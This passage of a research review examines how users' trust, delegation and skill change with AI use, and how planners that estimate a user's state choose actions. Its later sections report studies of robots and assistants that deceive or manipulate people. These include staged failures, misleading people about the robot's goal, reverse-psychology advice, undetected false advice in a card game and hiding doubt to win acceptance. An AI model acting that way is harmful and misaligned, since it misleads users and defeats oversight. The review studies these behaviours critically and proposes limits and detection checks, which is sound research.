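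With real data, this prediction would be very uncertain. If each task is scored only as right or wrong, each skill estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, while the changes between windows are 0.02 to 0.04. The decay rate then has a standard error of about 1. A true rate of 0.5 would be compatible with the data, and at that rate the same person would end at full skill. Fitting many people together would help, but only if they have similar learning and decay rates.

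Huang and Vishnoi also list results that would count against their model, such as finding that a person's estimated basin doesn't predict their later unaided performance, or that early reliance has no effect on later skill among people who started with equal skill. Finding an effect of early reliance would not strongly support the model, because the three-term equation for skill, which has no tipping point, also predicts that heavy early delegation leaves people less skilled for a while. A test for two basins has to run long enough to show whether people with different starting points eventually converge.

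### Different states behind the same data

Better data can't always solve the problem, because different states may produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust with their self-confidence. Consider a self-assured analyst and an unsure one:

| | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Difference after learning that the assistant is right 75% of the time |
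|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assured analyst | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Unsure analyst | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Both analysts prefer the assistant by the same margin, so their choices between using it and working alone would not distinguish them, however many we observed. A response bias toward accepting answers is ambiguous in the same way, since it could come from trust in the assistant or from doubt about oneself. Yet accurate information about the assistant would make the self-assured analyst less willing to delegate and the unsure analyst more willing.

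Ratings could distinguish the self-assured analyst from the unsure one if both use the rating scale in the same way. Letting each analyst also hand the question to a colleague they know to be right 75% of the time would distinguish them too, because the self-assured analyst would still choose the assistant and the unsure analyst would choose the colleague.

Changes in skill are also easy to misread. Suppose a group of analysts uses the assistant for a year, a similar group works without it, and new accounting rules make everyone's questions harder.

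| | Start of year, alone | End of year, with AI | End of year, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Worked without it | 0.70 | n/a | 0.60 |

When the assistant goes down at the end of the year, its users' accuracy falls by 0.23. This fall shows only that they are missing a useful tool, not that their reliance on AI is to blame. Their accuracy without the assistant is 0.08 lower than it was a year earlier, but this comparison is also misleading because the new rules would have lowered their scores anyway. Compared with the other group, their accuracy is 0.02 higher.

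Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues contrast such comparisons with *fluent dependence*, a concept from Anderson and Zaza (2026). Fluent dependence is a problem of validity, because polished AI-assisted work can meet a standard even though the person hasn't developed the ability it seems to demonstrate. Anderson and Zaza propose testing for it with paired tasks, one with AI and one without. In the example, the gap between the two is 0.23, the same quantity as functional dependence. The gap helps an examiner decide what a piece of work proves about its author, but it doesn't show whether using AI changed that person. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) raises the same validity problem for English exams, where a score on an AI-assisted writing task may reflect prompting, familiarity with the tool and judgement of its output as well as knowledge of English.

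### Comparing two histories

To measure that change, the *Residual Human States* framework of Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues compares two histories of interaction at a stated time after they end:

$$\Delta X(\tau) = X_\tau(\Gamma) - X_\tau(\Gamma^c).$$

$\Gamma$ is the history of interest, $\Gamma^c$ is the comparison history, and $\tau$ is the time since they ended. The comparison history can include AI use, such as a year with an assistant that gave hints instead of answers. Nobody can live through both histories, so a study has to compare the averages of similar groups, ideally formed by random assignment.

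The framework has four propositions:

- Multidimensionality: one history can have several effects on a person, some good and some bad.
- Policy dependence: the effects can depend on how the AI gives help, not just on whether it is available.
- Horizon dissociation: better performance with AI doesn't establish that the person will be more capable later.
- Temporal persistence: the difference between two histories can last, shrink or grow after they end.

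Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues match each proposition to one of the experiments discussed earlier: the medical students who picked up an AI's bias, the students who got feedback on diagnoses, the Turkish mathematics trial, and the conversations that corrected false beliefs. They chose these studies as illustrations, and none was designed to test the framework.

The propositions are also easy to satisfy, because each is a claim that something can happen. One good example supports such a claim, and almost no result could refute it. The framework is more useful as a set of rules for reporting results, because it requires researchers to name the comparison group, the time of the test and the part of the state they measured. It also distinguishes finding no difference from showing that there is none. To report that a skill was preserved, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference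 would be negligible, then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

### Effects that fade because the comparison group moves

The reanalysis of the false-belief experiment shows why the comparison group matters. Over two months, the gap in false beliefs between people who had talked to the correcting AI and people who had talked to the neutral one narrowed by 15.8 points. Weakening beliefs in the neutral group accounted for 9.8 of those points (62%), so the narrowing does not mean that the correction wore off by about 16 points.

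Against people who had read a textbook passage, the advantage of the correcting AI was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 after two months. Here the researchers detected no fading, because false beliefs had returned by similar amounts in both groups. So the effect of the same conversation either faded substantially or roughly held steady, depending on the comparison. (The data are also compatible with a change of about 7 points in the gap with the textbook group, which would be most of the original advantage.)

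The 62% figure is uncertain. The researchers picked each participant's strongest false belief, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme when people repeat them, which may explain part of the neutral group's improvement. A fifth of that group also didn't return after two months. If the missing people's false beliefs were 30 points stronger than the analysis assumed, the neutral group's share of the change would fall to 39%, or to about 53% if adjusted ratings are kept within the 100-point scale.

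### Measuring delegation within a task

So far we have counted delegation in whole questions. Someone who builds an application with a coding agent instead delegates many small pieces of one long task, and the *Offloading Score* measures this kind of delegation.

A program records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of $n$ steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then writes out the steps an average person would have needed without it. This gives an imagined workflow of $m$ steps, and the score is

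$$\frac{m-n}{m}.$$

Suppose a developer takes ten steps, two of them with AI, and those two would have taken twelve steps by hand. Then $m$ is 20 and the score is 0.5.

Human reviewers rated more than 85% of a sample of the imagined steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility. The score fell when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps from the workflows, but stayed about the same when they reworded the steps or used a different model to generate them.

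They also had 40 freelance developers build web applications using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four, because earlier research shows that time pressure increases reliance. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of code that came from AI (15% against 5%) or in self-reported mental load (3.63 against 3.56).

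This is reasonable evidence that the score measures reliance, but weaker evidence that it does so better than simpler measures. The share of AI-written code tripled under time pressure but narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.07$), so a slightly larger study might have detected that difference too. The share of steps that involved AI, which can be calculated without an imagined workflow, was significantly higher in the one-hour group (16%) than in the four-hour group (10%). Both groups used AI for about the same number of steps (17 and 18 on average), but people with more time did more steps by hand.

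The score's link to understanding is also weak. Afterwards, the developers answered questions about how their own code worked, and their answers correlated with the score at only −0.145. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded the 30% of developers who had both moderate-to-high scores and good recall, but excluding people who don't fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger. Several of the excluded developers reported using AI for features they didn't know how to build, and the researchers suggest that high reliance can be appropriate when people use AI to learn.

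Because the imagined workflow is an average person's, the score also can't distinguish a developer who saved an hour from one who could never have written the feature. This may not matter for measuring delegation, but it means the score can't replace a probe of skill.

Chiatti and colleagues propose recording *delegation traces*, which keep three parts of the process separate:

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \langle s_t, o_t, r_t\rangle.$$

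Scope $s_t$ is how much of the task the user hands over and how central that part is. Oversight $o_t$ is what they inspect or verify afterwards, and recovery $r_t$ is whether they notice a problem and take back control. If the analyst hands over a whole report, checks its figures and rewrites one faulty section, a single number for delegation would rank her as more reliant than a colleague who hands over one paragraph and never reads it. The trace would show that she supervised more closely.

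Delegation traces are still a proposal. Chiatti and colleagues have not built a system to record them, tested whether they predict anything, or specified how to quantify scope, oversight or recovery. Their experiment asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, whether on a similar future task they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify, or delegate fully. Even at the highest of five trust ratings, people chose to verify 37 times and to delegate fully 27 times. This supports recording oversight separately from trust, but the experiment measured intentions, while traces would record behaviour.

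### Four tests for a state variable

The requirements at the start of this report were that a variable should persist, change with use and improve prediction. Given the problems above, a variable should pass four practical tests:

1. Researchers can measure it separately from the behaviour it explains.
2. It lasts from one occasion to the next.
3. An intervention can change it, and behaviour then changes as the model predicts.
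4. It improves predictions for new people or later periods, compared with a model that leaves it out.

Trust needs to be measured separately from use, because otherwise researchers can infer high trust from frequent use and then explain the frequent use by high trust. The Markov model of reliance has this problem because its hidden states are given trust labels based on how often people accepted recommendations.

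Testing on new data matters because adding a variable almost always improves a model's fit to the data used to estimate it. The competing model also has to be good. If it leaves out past behaviour, adding a trust rating may improve its predictions only because the rating reflects how much the person has been using the AI.

| Variable | Separate measurement | Persistence | Response to intervention | Prediction on new data |
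|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings | Over trials, probably over days | Usually follows faults and reliability, but not in every experiment | Unclear once a model includes past behaviour |
| Delegation | Logs | Within a session | Starting with AI increased later use | Past use helps, but mostly in tests on the same data |
| Checking | Records of what people inspect | Little evidence | Increases after training with failures | Little evidence |
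| Skill | Probe tasks | Months or years | Improves with practice | Needed, because assisted scores mispredict unaided work |
| Awareness | Estimates compared with logs and probes | Little evidence | Feedback changed use, but nobody measured beliefs about use | Little evidence |

Skill has the strongest case for inclusion as a state variable. Delegation meets the measurement requirement only in a limited sense, because a log records the behaviour itself. To show that past delegation has an effect separate from people's beliefs, researchers have to measure those beliefs too.

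In the experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, when a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. This is weaker evidence that a model needs a trust variable than it looks. People rated their trust immediately before choosing, so they may have wanted to be consistent, and Chiatti and colleagues tested the relationship on the same data they used to estimate it. A better test would use one day's trust rating to predict the next day's delegation in people whose data weren't used to fit the model, and would compare that prediction with one based only on the first day's delegation.

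Trust alone may not explain delegation. In the same data, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task, even with trust held constant. A growing habit could explain this, but so could fatigue or familiarity with the task.

For checking and awareness, the problem is mostly missing data. Few studies record what people inspect over several sessions, and hardly any ask people to estimate their own AI use and then follow those people over time. Anyone who includes these variables in a model now is guessing what such studies would find.

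### When behaviour alone is enough

A simpler model would leave out the hidden variables and predict a user's behaviour from their past behaviour. If the analyst handed 60% of her questions to the AI last month, the model would forecast 60% next month, perhaps adjusted for deadlines or recent errors. This approach requires no questionnaires, and anyone with the log can check the forecasts.

Behaviour during AI use may help predict unaided performance. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve a Connect Four or Othello puzzle while chatting with an AI, then solve similar puzzles alone. The AI always had access to the best next move, so differences in the quality of its solutions couldn't explain the results. People who explained their own thinking to the AI tended to do better alone afterwards (a correlation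 of 0.36), while those who asked it directly for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22).

Better players may simply think aloud more. Li, Bianchi and colleagues excluded people who described themselves as skilled, but before the chat they otherwise measured ability only by the player's first move and confidence in it. For prediction, it doesn't matter whether thinking aloud causes the improvement. But a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the differences between people, so a chat log is far from a substitute for a probe task, though it could help an employer decide whom to test first.

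Models based on behaviour alone are most likely to fail when conditions change. The self-assured analyst and the unsure analyst have identical logs, so such a model would predict that both respond the same way to news about the assistant's reliability, and it would be wrong about at least one. Similarly, two analysts who delegate everything may leave the same record even if only one could cope with an outage.

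The log is probably enough for an employer who only wants to know how many questions the assistant will receive next week. An employer planning for an outage needs some probe tasks, and one planning to publish the assistant's error rate needs to know what staff currently believe about it.

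## AI systems that estimate a user's state and act on it

If the pension fund's assistant could detect that the analyst trusted its forecasts too much, or was losing a skill she still needed, it could show a warning, give a hint instead of an answer, or leave the next question to her. Each response would also change her trust or skill, so a well-designed assistant would have to choose its actions partly for their effect on her.

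### Planning when part of the state is hidden

Researchers usually treat this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the state fully summarises the past, and "partially observable" means that the system can't see all of it. The system keeps a probability distribution over the hidden part, known as its *belief*. It then chooses actions to maximise the expected total reward

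$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the analyst's trust is either high or low, and the assistant starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. She accepts an answer unchecked 90% of the time if her trust is high and 40% of the time if it is low. If she accepts an answer unchecked, the probability of high trust rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.69. If she checks it instead, the probability falls to 0.14. The assistant also predicts how her trust will change. If a correct answer turns low trust into high trust one time in five, then a correct answer raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.75.

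A planner repeats this calculation for future steps, covering the actions it could take and the ways she might respond. An action with little immediate reward can therefore be worth taking because it reveals or changes her trust.

The actions can be modest. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant estimates the user's cognitive limits and chooses whether to do nothing, suggest an action or remind the user of something they saw earlier. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes work by Noti and Chen in which teams did better when a system decided whether to show the AI's advice.

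### The table-clearing robot

The best-known planner of this kind is the Trust-POMDP, which Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues present in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The team's reward depends on what happens:

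| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

In the model, trust determines $b$, the probability of success that the person expects. If $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the rewards for success and failure, the chance that the person lets the robot continue is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F]}}.$$

If $b$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, this chance goes from 65% to 71% for a bottle, from 40% to 80% for the can, and from 14% to 86% for the glass. Trust therefore matters much more for the glass than for the bottles. The Trust-POMDP starts with the bottles, to build trust with little at stake, and leaves the glass until last. A planner that ignores changes in trust starts with the glass because it carries the largest reward.

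Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot. They then compared the two planners in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20, in which the robot never failed. Online, people working with the Trust-POMDP stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team's total reward was significantly higher in both experiments.

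These results show that the order matters, but they are weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust. A fixed rule of starting with the least risky object would also put the bottles first, and neither experiment tested such a rule. Adding trust to the model of people's choices raised its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.4 to −153.4. The trust version has at least three more parameters, and under a common rule of thumb (the Akaike criterion), each should raise the log-likelihood by at least one, so the better fit roughly offsets the added parameters.

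### Failing on purpose

High trust becomes a problem if the robot is likely to break the glass. With a 90% chance of failure, letting it continue gives an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person steps in. Chen and colleagues computed the best policy for this case after adding deliberate failure to the robot's possible actions and cutting the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

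The robot now reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is probably low already, and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass.

The robot gives up at most 0.9 in reward by failing with three bottles. This is worthwhile if the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass falls by more than about 12 percentage points as a result. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the chance would have to fall by more than 38 points. So a small change in the reward table can determine whether the robot deceives people.

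In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Maximising trust can therefore harm the team when the system is unreliable. But Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only in simulation, and real people might conclude that the robot was broken and stop using it.

Another reason for the deception is that the robot has to reach for every object and can't speak. If it could leave the glass to the person, or signal that it would probably drop the glass, it would have no reason to fail with the bottles on purpose.

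Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, gave a robot a more open way to show its limits. Their planner's bonus is the overlap between the robot's true probabilities of success and failure and the probabilities the person believes, so it rewards accurate beliefs, whether that means more trust or less. If someone expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time and it actually succeeds 60% of the time, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, while an accurate belief scores 1.

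Lee and colleagues had 28 people each do five rounds of a shopping task with either this robot or a comparison robot that didn't model abilities. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and it could show this by hovering above them. Teams with the robot that modelled abilities earned more over the last three rounds, and people reported trusting it more. The comparison robot lacked both the model of abilities and the bonus, so we can't tell from this experiment which one helped.

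### Robots that take advantage of trust

The table-clearing robot has the same goal as the person. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) asked what happens when a robot's goal differs from the person's and the person doesn't know the robot's goal.

In one example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't carry plates at the same time. Both get 1 point for every plate that reaches the table, whoever carries it. For carrying $u$ plates in a turn, the robot loses $0.2u^2$ points and the person loses $0.25u^2$. If the person knows the robot's penalty, the robot carries two plates each turn. The robot ends with 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 points and the person with 4.

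Now suppose the person doesn't know the robot's cost factor and assumes that it acts straightforwardly. A straightforward robot would carry two plates if the factor were below 1/3, and one if it were between 1/3 and 1. The robot therefore brings one plate to mislead the person, who infers that the factor is between 1/3 and 1 and fetches the next two. The robot ends with 2.8 points, a gain of 0.4, and the person ends with 2, a loss of 2.

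Suspicion doesn't always protect the person. Someone who knows the robot may be misleading them, and has good reason to expect its costs to be low, won't fetch the plates. But someone just as suspicious who thinks all cost factors up to 1.5 are equally likely will still fetch them.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with help from a robot. In one condition the robot always helped. In the other, its objective also rewarded getting the person involved, and it began by knocking the pendulum off balance. People worked more with this second robot, and the pendulum spent less time upright. They also agreed less that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright (3.45 on a seven-point scale, against 5.60). The second robot had misled them about its goal, apparently without their noticing, since they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.05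 against 5.45, not a significant difference).

Losey and Sadigh suggest that this technique could be useful in rehabilitation, where robots often help too much and patients need to do more for themselves. The same policy could also get more effort out of someone who doesn't benefit from it.

An assistant rewarded for compliance would have a similar incentive to exploit trust. Suppose it is 60% sure of a forecast, and the analyst would be right 70% of the time on her own. She accepts 95% of such forecasts if the assistant states them plainly and 50% if it admits its doubt. Admitting doubt raises the accuracy of her final answers from 60.5% to 65% but nearly halves acceptance, so the assistant would hide its doubt unless it were rewarded for her accuracy instead.

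### Reverse psychology

A planner's behaviour also depends on its model of what people do when they distrust it. Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear protective gear. A distrustful person ignores the advice and uses their own judgement in the *disuse* model, but does the opposite of what the robot advises in the *reverse-psychology* model.

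Under the reverse psychology model, a person with trust of 0.2 has an 80% chance of doing the opposite of what the robot advises. If the person needs the gear, the robot does better by advising against it. That advice then turns out to be wrong, so trust falls further and the person is even more likely to do the opposite at the next site. Very low trust is therefore almost as useful to the robot as very high trust. When the robot is rewarded only for the mission, it pushes a distrustful person's trust even lower.

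To correct the robot's manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a reward for advice that turns out to be right and so builds trust. The reward is about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last. When they computed the robot's best policy at each site, the manipulation largely disappeared until the final site, where future trust has no value.

These are the average mission scores for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

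| Robot assumes | Person actually | Mission reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Does the opposite | −768 | −833 |
| Reverse psychology | Uses own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| Disuse | Uses own judgement | −711 | −713 |
| Disuse | Does the opposite | −878 | −877 |

A robot that assumes disuse doesn't manipulate. Manipulation improves the score by 110 points if the person does the opposite of what the robot advises, but lowers it by 98 if the person uses their own judgement. A robot that doesn't know how the person will respond should therefore manipulate only if it thinks the chance of them doing the opposite is at least 47%. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but they have no data on how often people do the opposite of what a robot advises. For most kinds of advice, the chance seems unlikely to be that high.

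Rewarding trust can also have an unwelcome effect. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a card game in which an opponent lays cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that knows the truth advises its human partner whether to challenge. A challenge turns the cards over and can expose false advice. If the partner doesn't challenge, the cards stay hidden. The robots used reverse psychology successfully this many times:

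| What the reward includes | Cards turned over | Cards stayed hidden | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 12% |
| Trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Trust only when it is low | 192 | 1,468 | 88% |

The last version reduced deception by more than half, and Yu and colleagues present it as a good balance between trust and performance. But most of the remaining deception was the kind the partner wouldn't discover. Rewarding a system for being trusted doesn't necessarily make it trustworthy, because undetected deception doesn't reduce trust. Rewarding accurate beliefs, as Lee and colleagues do, is better, at least if the system can measure what people believe.

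### Steering people toward what they can learn

Planners can also aim to improve a user's skill. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shared control, where a person and an AI both steer a vehicle. The method guides learners toward situations they are likely to learn from, such as a tight bend they can handle with help but not yet alone.

The method estimates how much can be learned in a situation $s$ by comparing the expected results with and without help:

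$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from } s \text{ with help}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from } s \text{ without help}].$$

This *learnability* is low when a situation is so easy that help is unnecessary or so hard that help makes no difference. After rescaling $\phi$ to lie between 0 and 1, the planner generates several short possible paths and scores each path $\tau$:

$$J(\tau) = w_1 \times \text{average learnability} + w_2 \times \text{task reward}.$$

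The AI takes the first action of the best path, then plans again. It also helps less where learnability, $\phi$, is high, by reducing its share of control from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1-\phi)$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, its share is 0.72 where $\phi = 0.1$ and 0.40 where $\phi = 0.5$.

Learnability is functional dependence measured in one situation. The method assumes that a large gap between assisted and unaided performance means there is a lot to learn, but practice can't close every gap. For example, a car's computer might avoid a skid by reacting faster than any human could.

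Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in a driving simulator, with 30 people in each. In the racing task, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps, and two more laps alone. During practice, they used the new method, ordinary blended control (80% expert, 20% learner), or no help. The parking task was similar, but had four practice attempts and a final test that included an unfamiliar starting angle.

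| Measure | New method against blended control | New method against practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided lap time | About 5 times the improvement | Less improvement |
| Unaided smoothness and similarity to an expert | More improvement | More improvement |
| Unaided parking, unfamiliar angle | Up to 7 times the improvement | More improvement |
| Collisions while practising racing | Similarly low | Less than half as many |
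| Collisions while practising parking | More | Fewer |

The large ratios need some caution because each group had only ten people, and a small gain under blended control inflates any ratio measured against it. People who practised alone improved most on lap time, which everyone had been asked to improve. The method therefore looks most useful where practising alone is dangerous or expensive. Everyone took the final test in the same session as the practice, so the results don't show whether the gains lasted. The paper presents the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but the participants were learners, so the study measured skill acquisition rather than retention.

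In these experiments, the system used a fixed estimate of learnability based on other novices rather than estimating each person's skill, although the racing version also took the driver's current speed and position into account. A system may therefore get some of the benefit of adapting to learners without building a profile of each one.

*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-racing coach that estimates a learner's skill, which it can't observe directly, and adjusts how much it corrects the controls. Its objective is the "value of independence", which is how well the learner would perform if the coach stopped helping immediately. Because this takes a lot of computation to calculate, the researchers trained the coach on simulated learners and rewarded it for increases in the learners' skill.

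In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches. The coach learned when to help from an invented model of how success and failure change skill, so its success with real people is encouraging. As with the driving study, results after 40 minutes of training are weak evidence of lasting skill.

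### When a worker should turn down the AI

Outside a training session, practice usually costs something. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model a worker with either low or high skill who faces three kinds of task. Training tasks build skill, repeated tasks build very little, and novel tasks are ones that only a skilled person can do well. The worker sees each task and either does it or delegates it. These are the rewards and chances for a low-skilled worker:

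| Task | Reward if the worker does it | Reward if the AI does it | Chance of becoming skilled by doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 15 | 30% |
| Repeated | 9 | 14 | 5% |
| Novel | 0 | 1 | 20% |

In a model by Yang and colleagues, a low-skilled worker has no chance of becoming skilled by delegating tasks to an AI, and a skilled worker earns 100 on a novel task. With a discount factor of 0.9, they find that the low-skilled worker should delegate repeated tasks but do training tasks alone, even though the AI would earn 5 more on those immediately.

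Let $G$ be the extra future value of being skilled. Doing a training task gives up 5 in immediate value and adds $0.9 \times 0.3 \times G$ in expected future value, so it is worthwhile if $G$ is above 18.5. A repeated task also gives up 5 but adds only $0.9 \times 0.05 \times G$, so it is worthwhile only if $G$ is above 111. If 40% of tasks are training, 50% are repeated and 10% are novel, $G$ is about 44. This is between the two thresholds, so the worker should split the work as Yang and colleagues suggest.

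The result depends heavily on how common novel tasks are and how well the AI does them. If training and repeated tasks stay in the same proportion, the worker should stop doing training tasks once novel tasks make up less than about 2.5% of all tasks. The worker should also stop if the AI can do novel tasks as well as a skilled worker, because skill then has almost no extra value. Yang and colleagues chose all the numbers for illustration and have no data on real workers.

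The result is similar in their model of a firm. When senior workers use AI, junior workers add nothing to current output and cost 3 per period in wages. The firm should still hire juniors and have them work without AI, because seniors sometimes leave and the firm can't hire replacements who are already trained.

An assistant could apply such a policy automatically by answering the analyst's repeated questions and giving only hints on training questions. But she would get less help with every training question, in return for a benefit she might not want or might never need.

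### The dispute over acting on the estimate

An assistant changes its users even if it doesn't model them, because every answer affects their trust and replaces some of their practice. This is a good reason to model them. For example, an assistant that answers a trainee's every question immediately may please her at first but leave her unable to do her job a year later.

An estimate of a user's state also shows when that user is easiest to mislead. If an assistant detects that an analyst hardly checks anything in the week before the quarterly accounts are due, it could flag its doubtful answers that week. An assistant rewarded when users accept its answers could instead present its weakest ones then. It could also lower her self-confidence, which in Lee and Moray's 1994 equation raises her use of the assistant as much as an equal rise in trust.

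One useful test for manipulation is whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. Deliberately failing with the bottles would stop working, because the person would learn nothing about the robot's ability from a staged failure. Hovering above the sweets would still work, and a driver can learn from a difficult bend even after hearing why the car is heading there. The test detects a lot of manipulation but not all of it. For example, an assistant could openly make working alone slow and irritating, and people would still delegate more.

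Paternalism is a separate worry, because a system can be completely open with users and still override what they want. Wang and colleagues describe coaching as a non-cooperative game in which the learner wants to perform well now and the coach wants the learner to perform well alone later. Putting the coach's goal first is fine when someone has signed up for drone lessons, but it is much harder to justify when an analyst has an hour to finish a report.

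The natural reply is to let users choose the goal. The analyst could ask for practice on forecasts and immediate answers to everything else, which amounts to setting $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately for each kind of question. She might still want an answer when she gets a hint, so the assistant should let her override her earlier choice. Someone who overrates her skill may never ask for practice, so she needs to see her results on probe tasks before choosing.

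Letting users choose a system's goals doesn't protect other people the system affects. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) describes a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The controller estimates whether that driver expects the car to give way, because people may stop yielding to a car they think is timid. A number between 0 and 1 sets the weight the controller gives to influence over the driver relative to the driver's trust. In a user study, people trusted this car significantly more than cars that kept their influence by being unpredictable. But on a real road, the other driver wouldn't have chosen that number or agreed to let the car shape their beliefs.

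Consent is also a weak protection at work. If the pension fund requires everyone to use the assistant, the analyst can't easily refuse to let it estimate her skill, and her manager might use the estimate to decide whom to dismiss. Limits on who can see the estimate and how long the system keeps it would probably protect her more than a consent form. Designers should also check whether they need a personal estimate, since the driving experiments produced useful results with data on other learners.

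Showing users the system's estimates of them would help to catch mistakes. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for calibrating trust while people use an AI, calculates initial trust by averaging questionnaire answers. According to its appendix, it doesn't reverse the scores for questions about privacy concerns and risk aversion, so people who worry more get higher trust scores. A worried user who saw a high score with an explanation could object, but if the score were hidden, the system would act on it uncorrected.

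Asking users what they want is often better than inferring it. Suppose a hint is worth 4 more than an answer to someone who wants to practise, and 6 less to someone who doesn't. If the assistant assigns equal probability to each case, giving a hint is worth −1 on average compared with just answering. If it asks first, it can give hints only to users who want to practise, which gains 2 on average, or 1.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the time and annoyance of the question. A planner can include asking this question among its possible actions, and doing so doesn't require a hidden profile of the user.

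Designers can also limit how a system may influence each variable:

| Variable | Acceptable influence | Influence to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Accurate information about reliability | Staged failures or hidden doubts |
| Self-confidence | Results of probe tasks | Discouragement that increases use |
| Delegation | Settings the user chose | Rewards to the system for more use |
| Checking | Sources that make errors easier to find | Presenting weak answers when checking is low |
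| Skill | Practice the user agreed to | Secretly withholding help |

Such limits are hard to enforce through the reward alone. The card-playing robot that used reverse psychology most often was not rewarded for raising or lowering trust. It manipulated its partner because that helped the team win. A rule about actions would be easier to check. For example, designers could forbid a system from giving advice that contradicts its own best estimate, then compare the two in its logs. This check would detect the manipulation in the card game and the threat search, but not by the robot that brought one plate, because it never gave advice. To detect that kind of influence, researchers have to ask people what they believe about the system and compare their answers with the facts, as Losey and Sadigh did with the pendulum.
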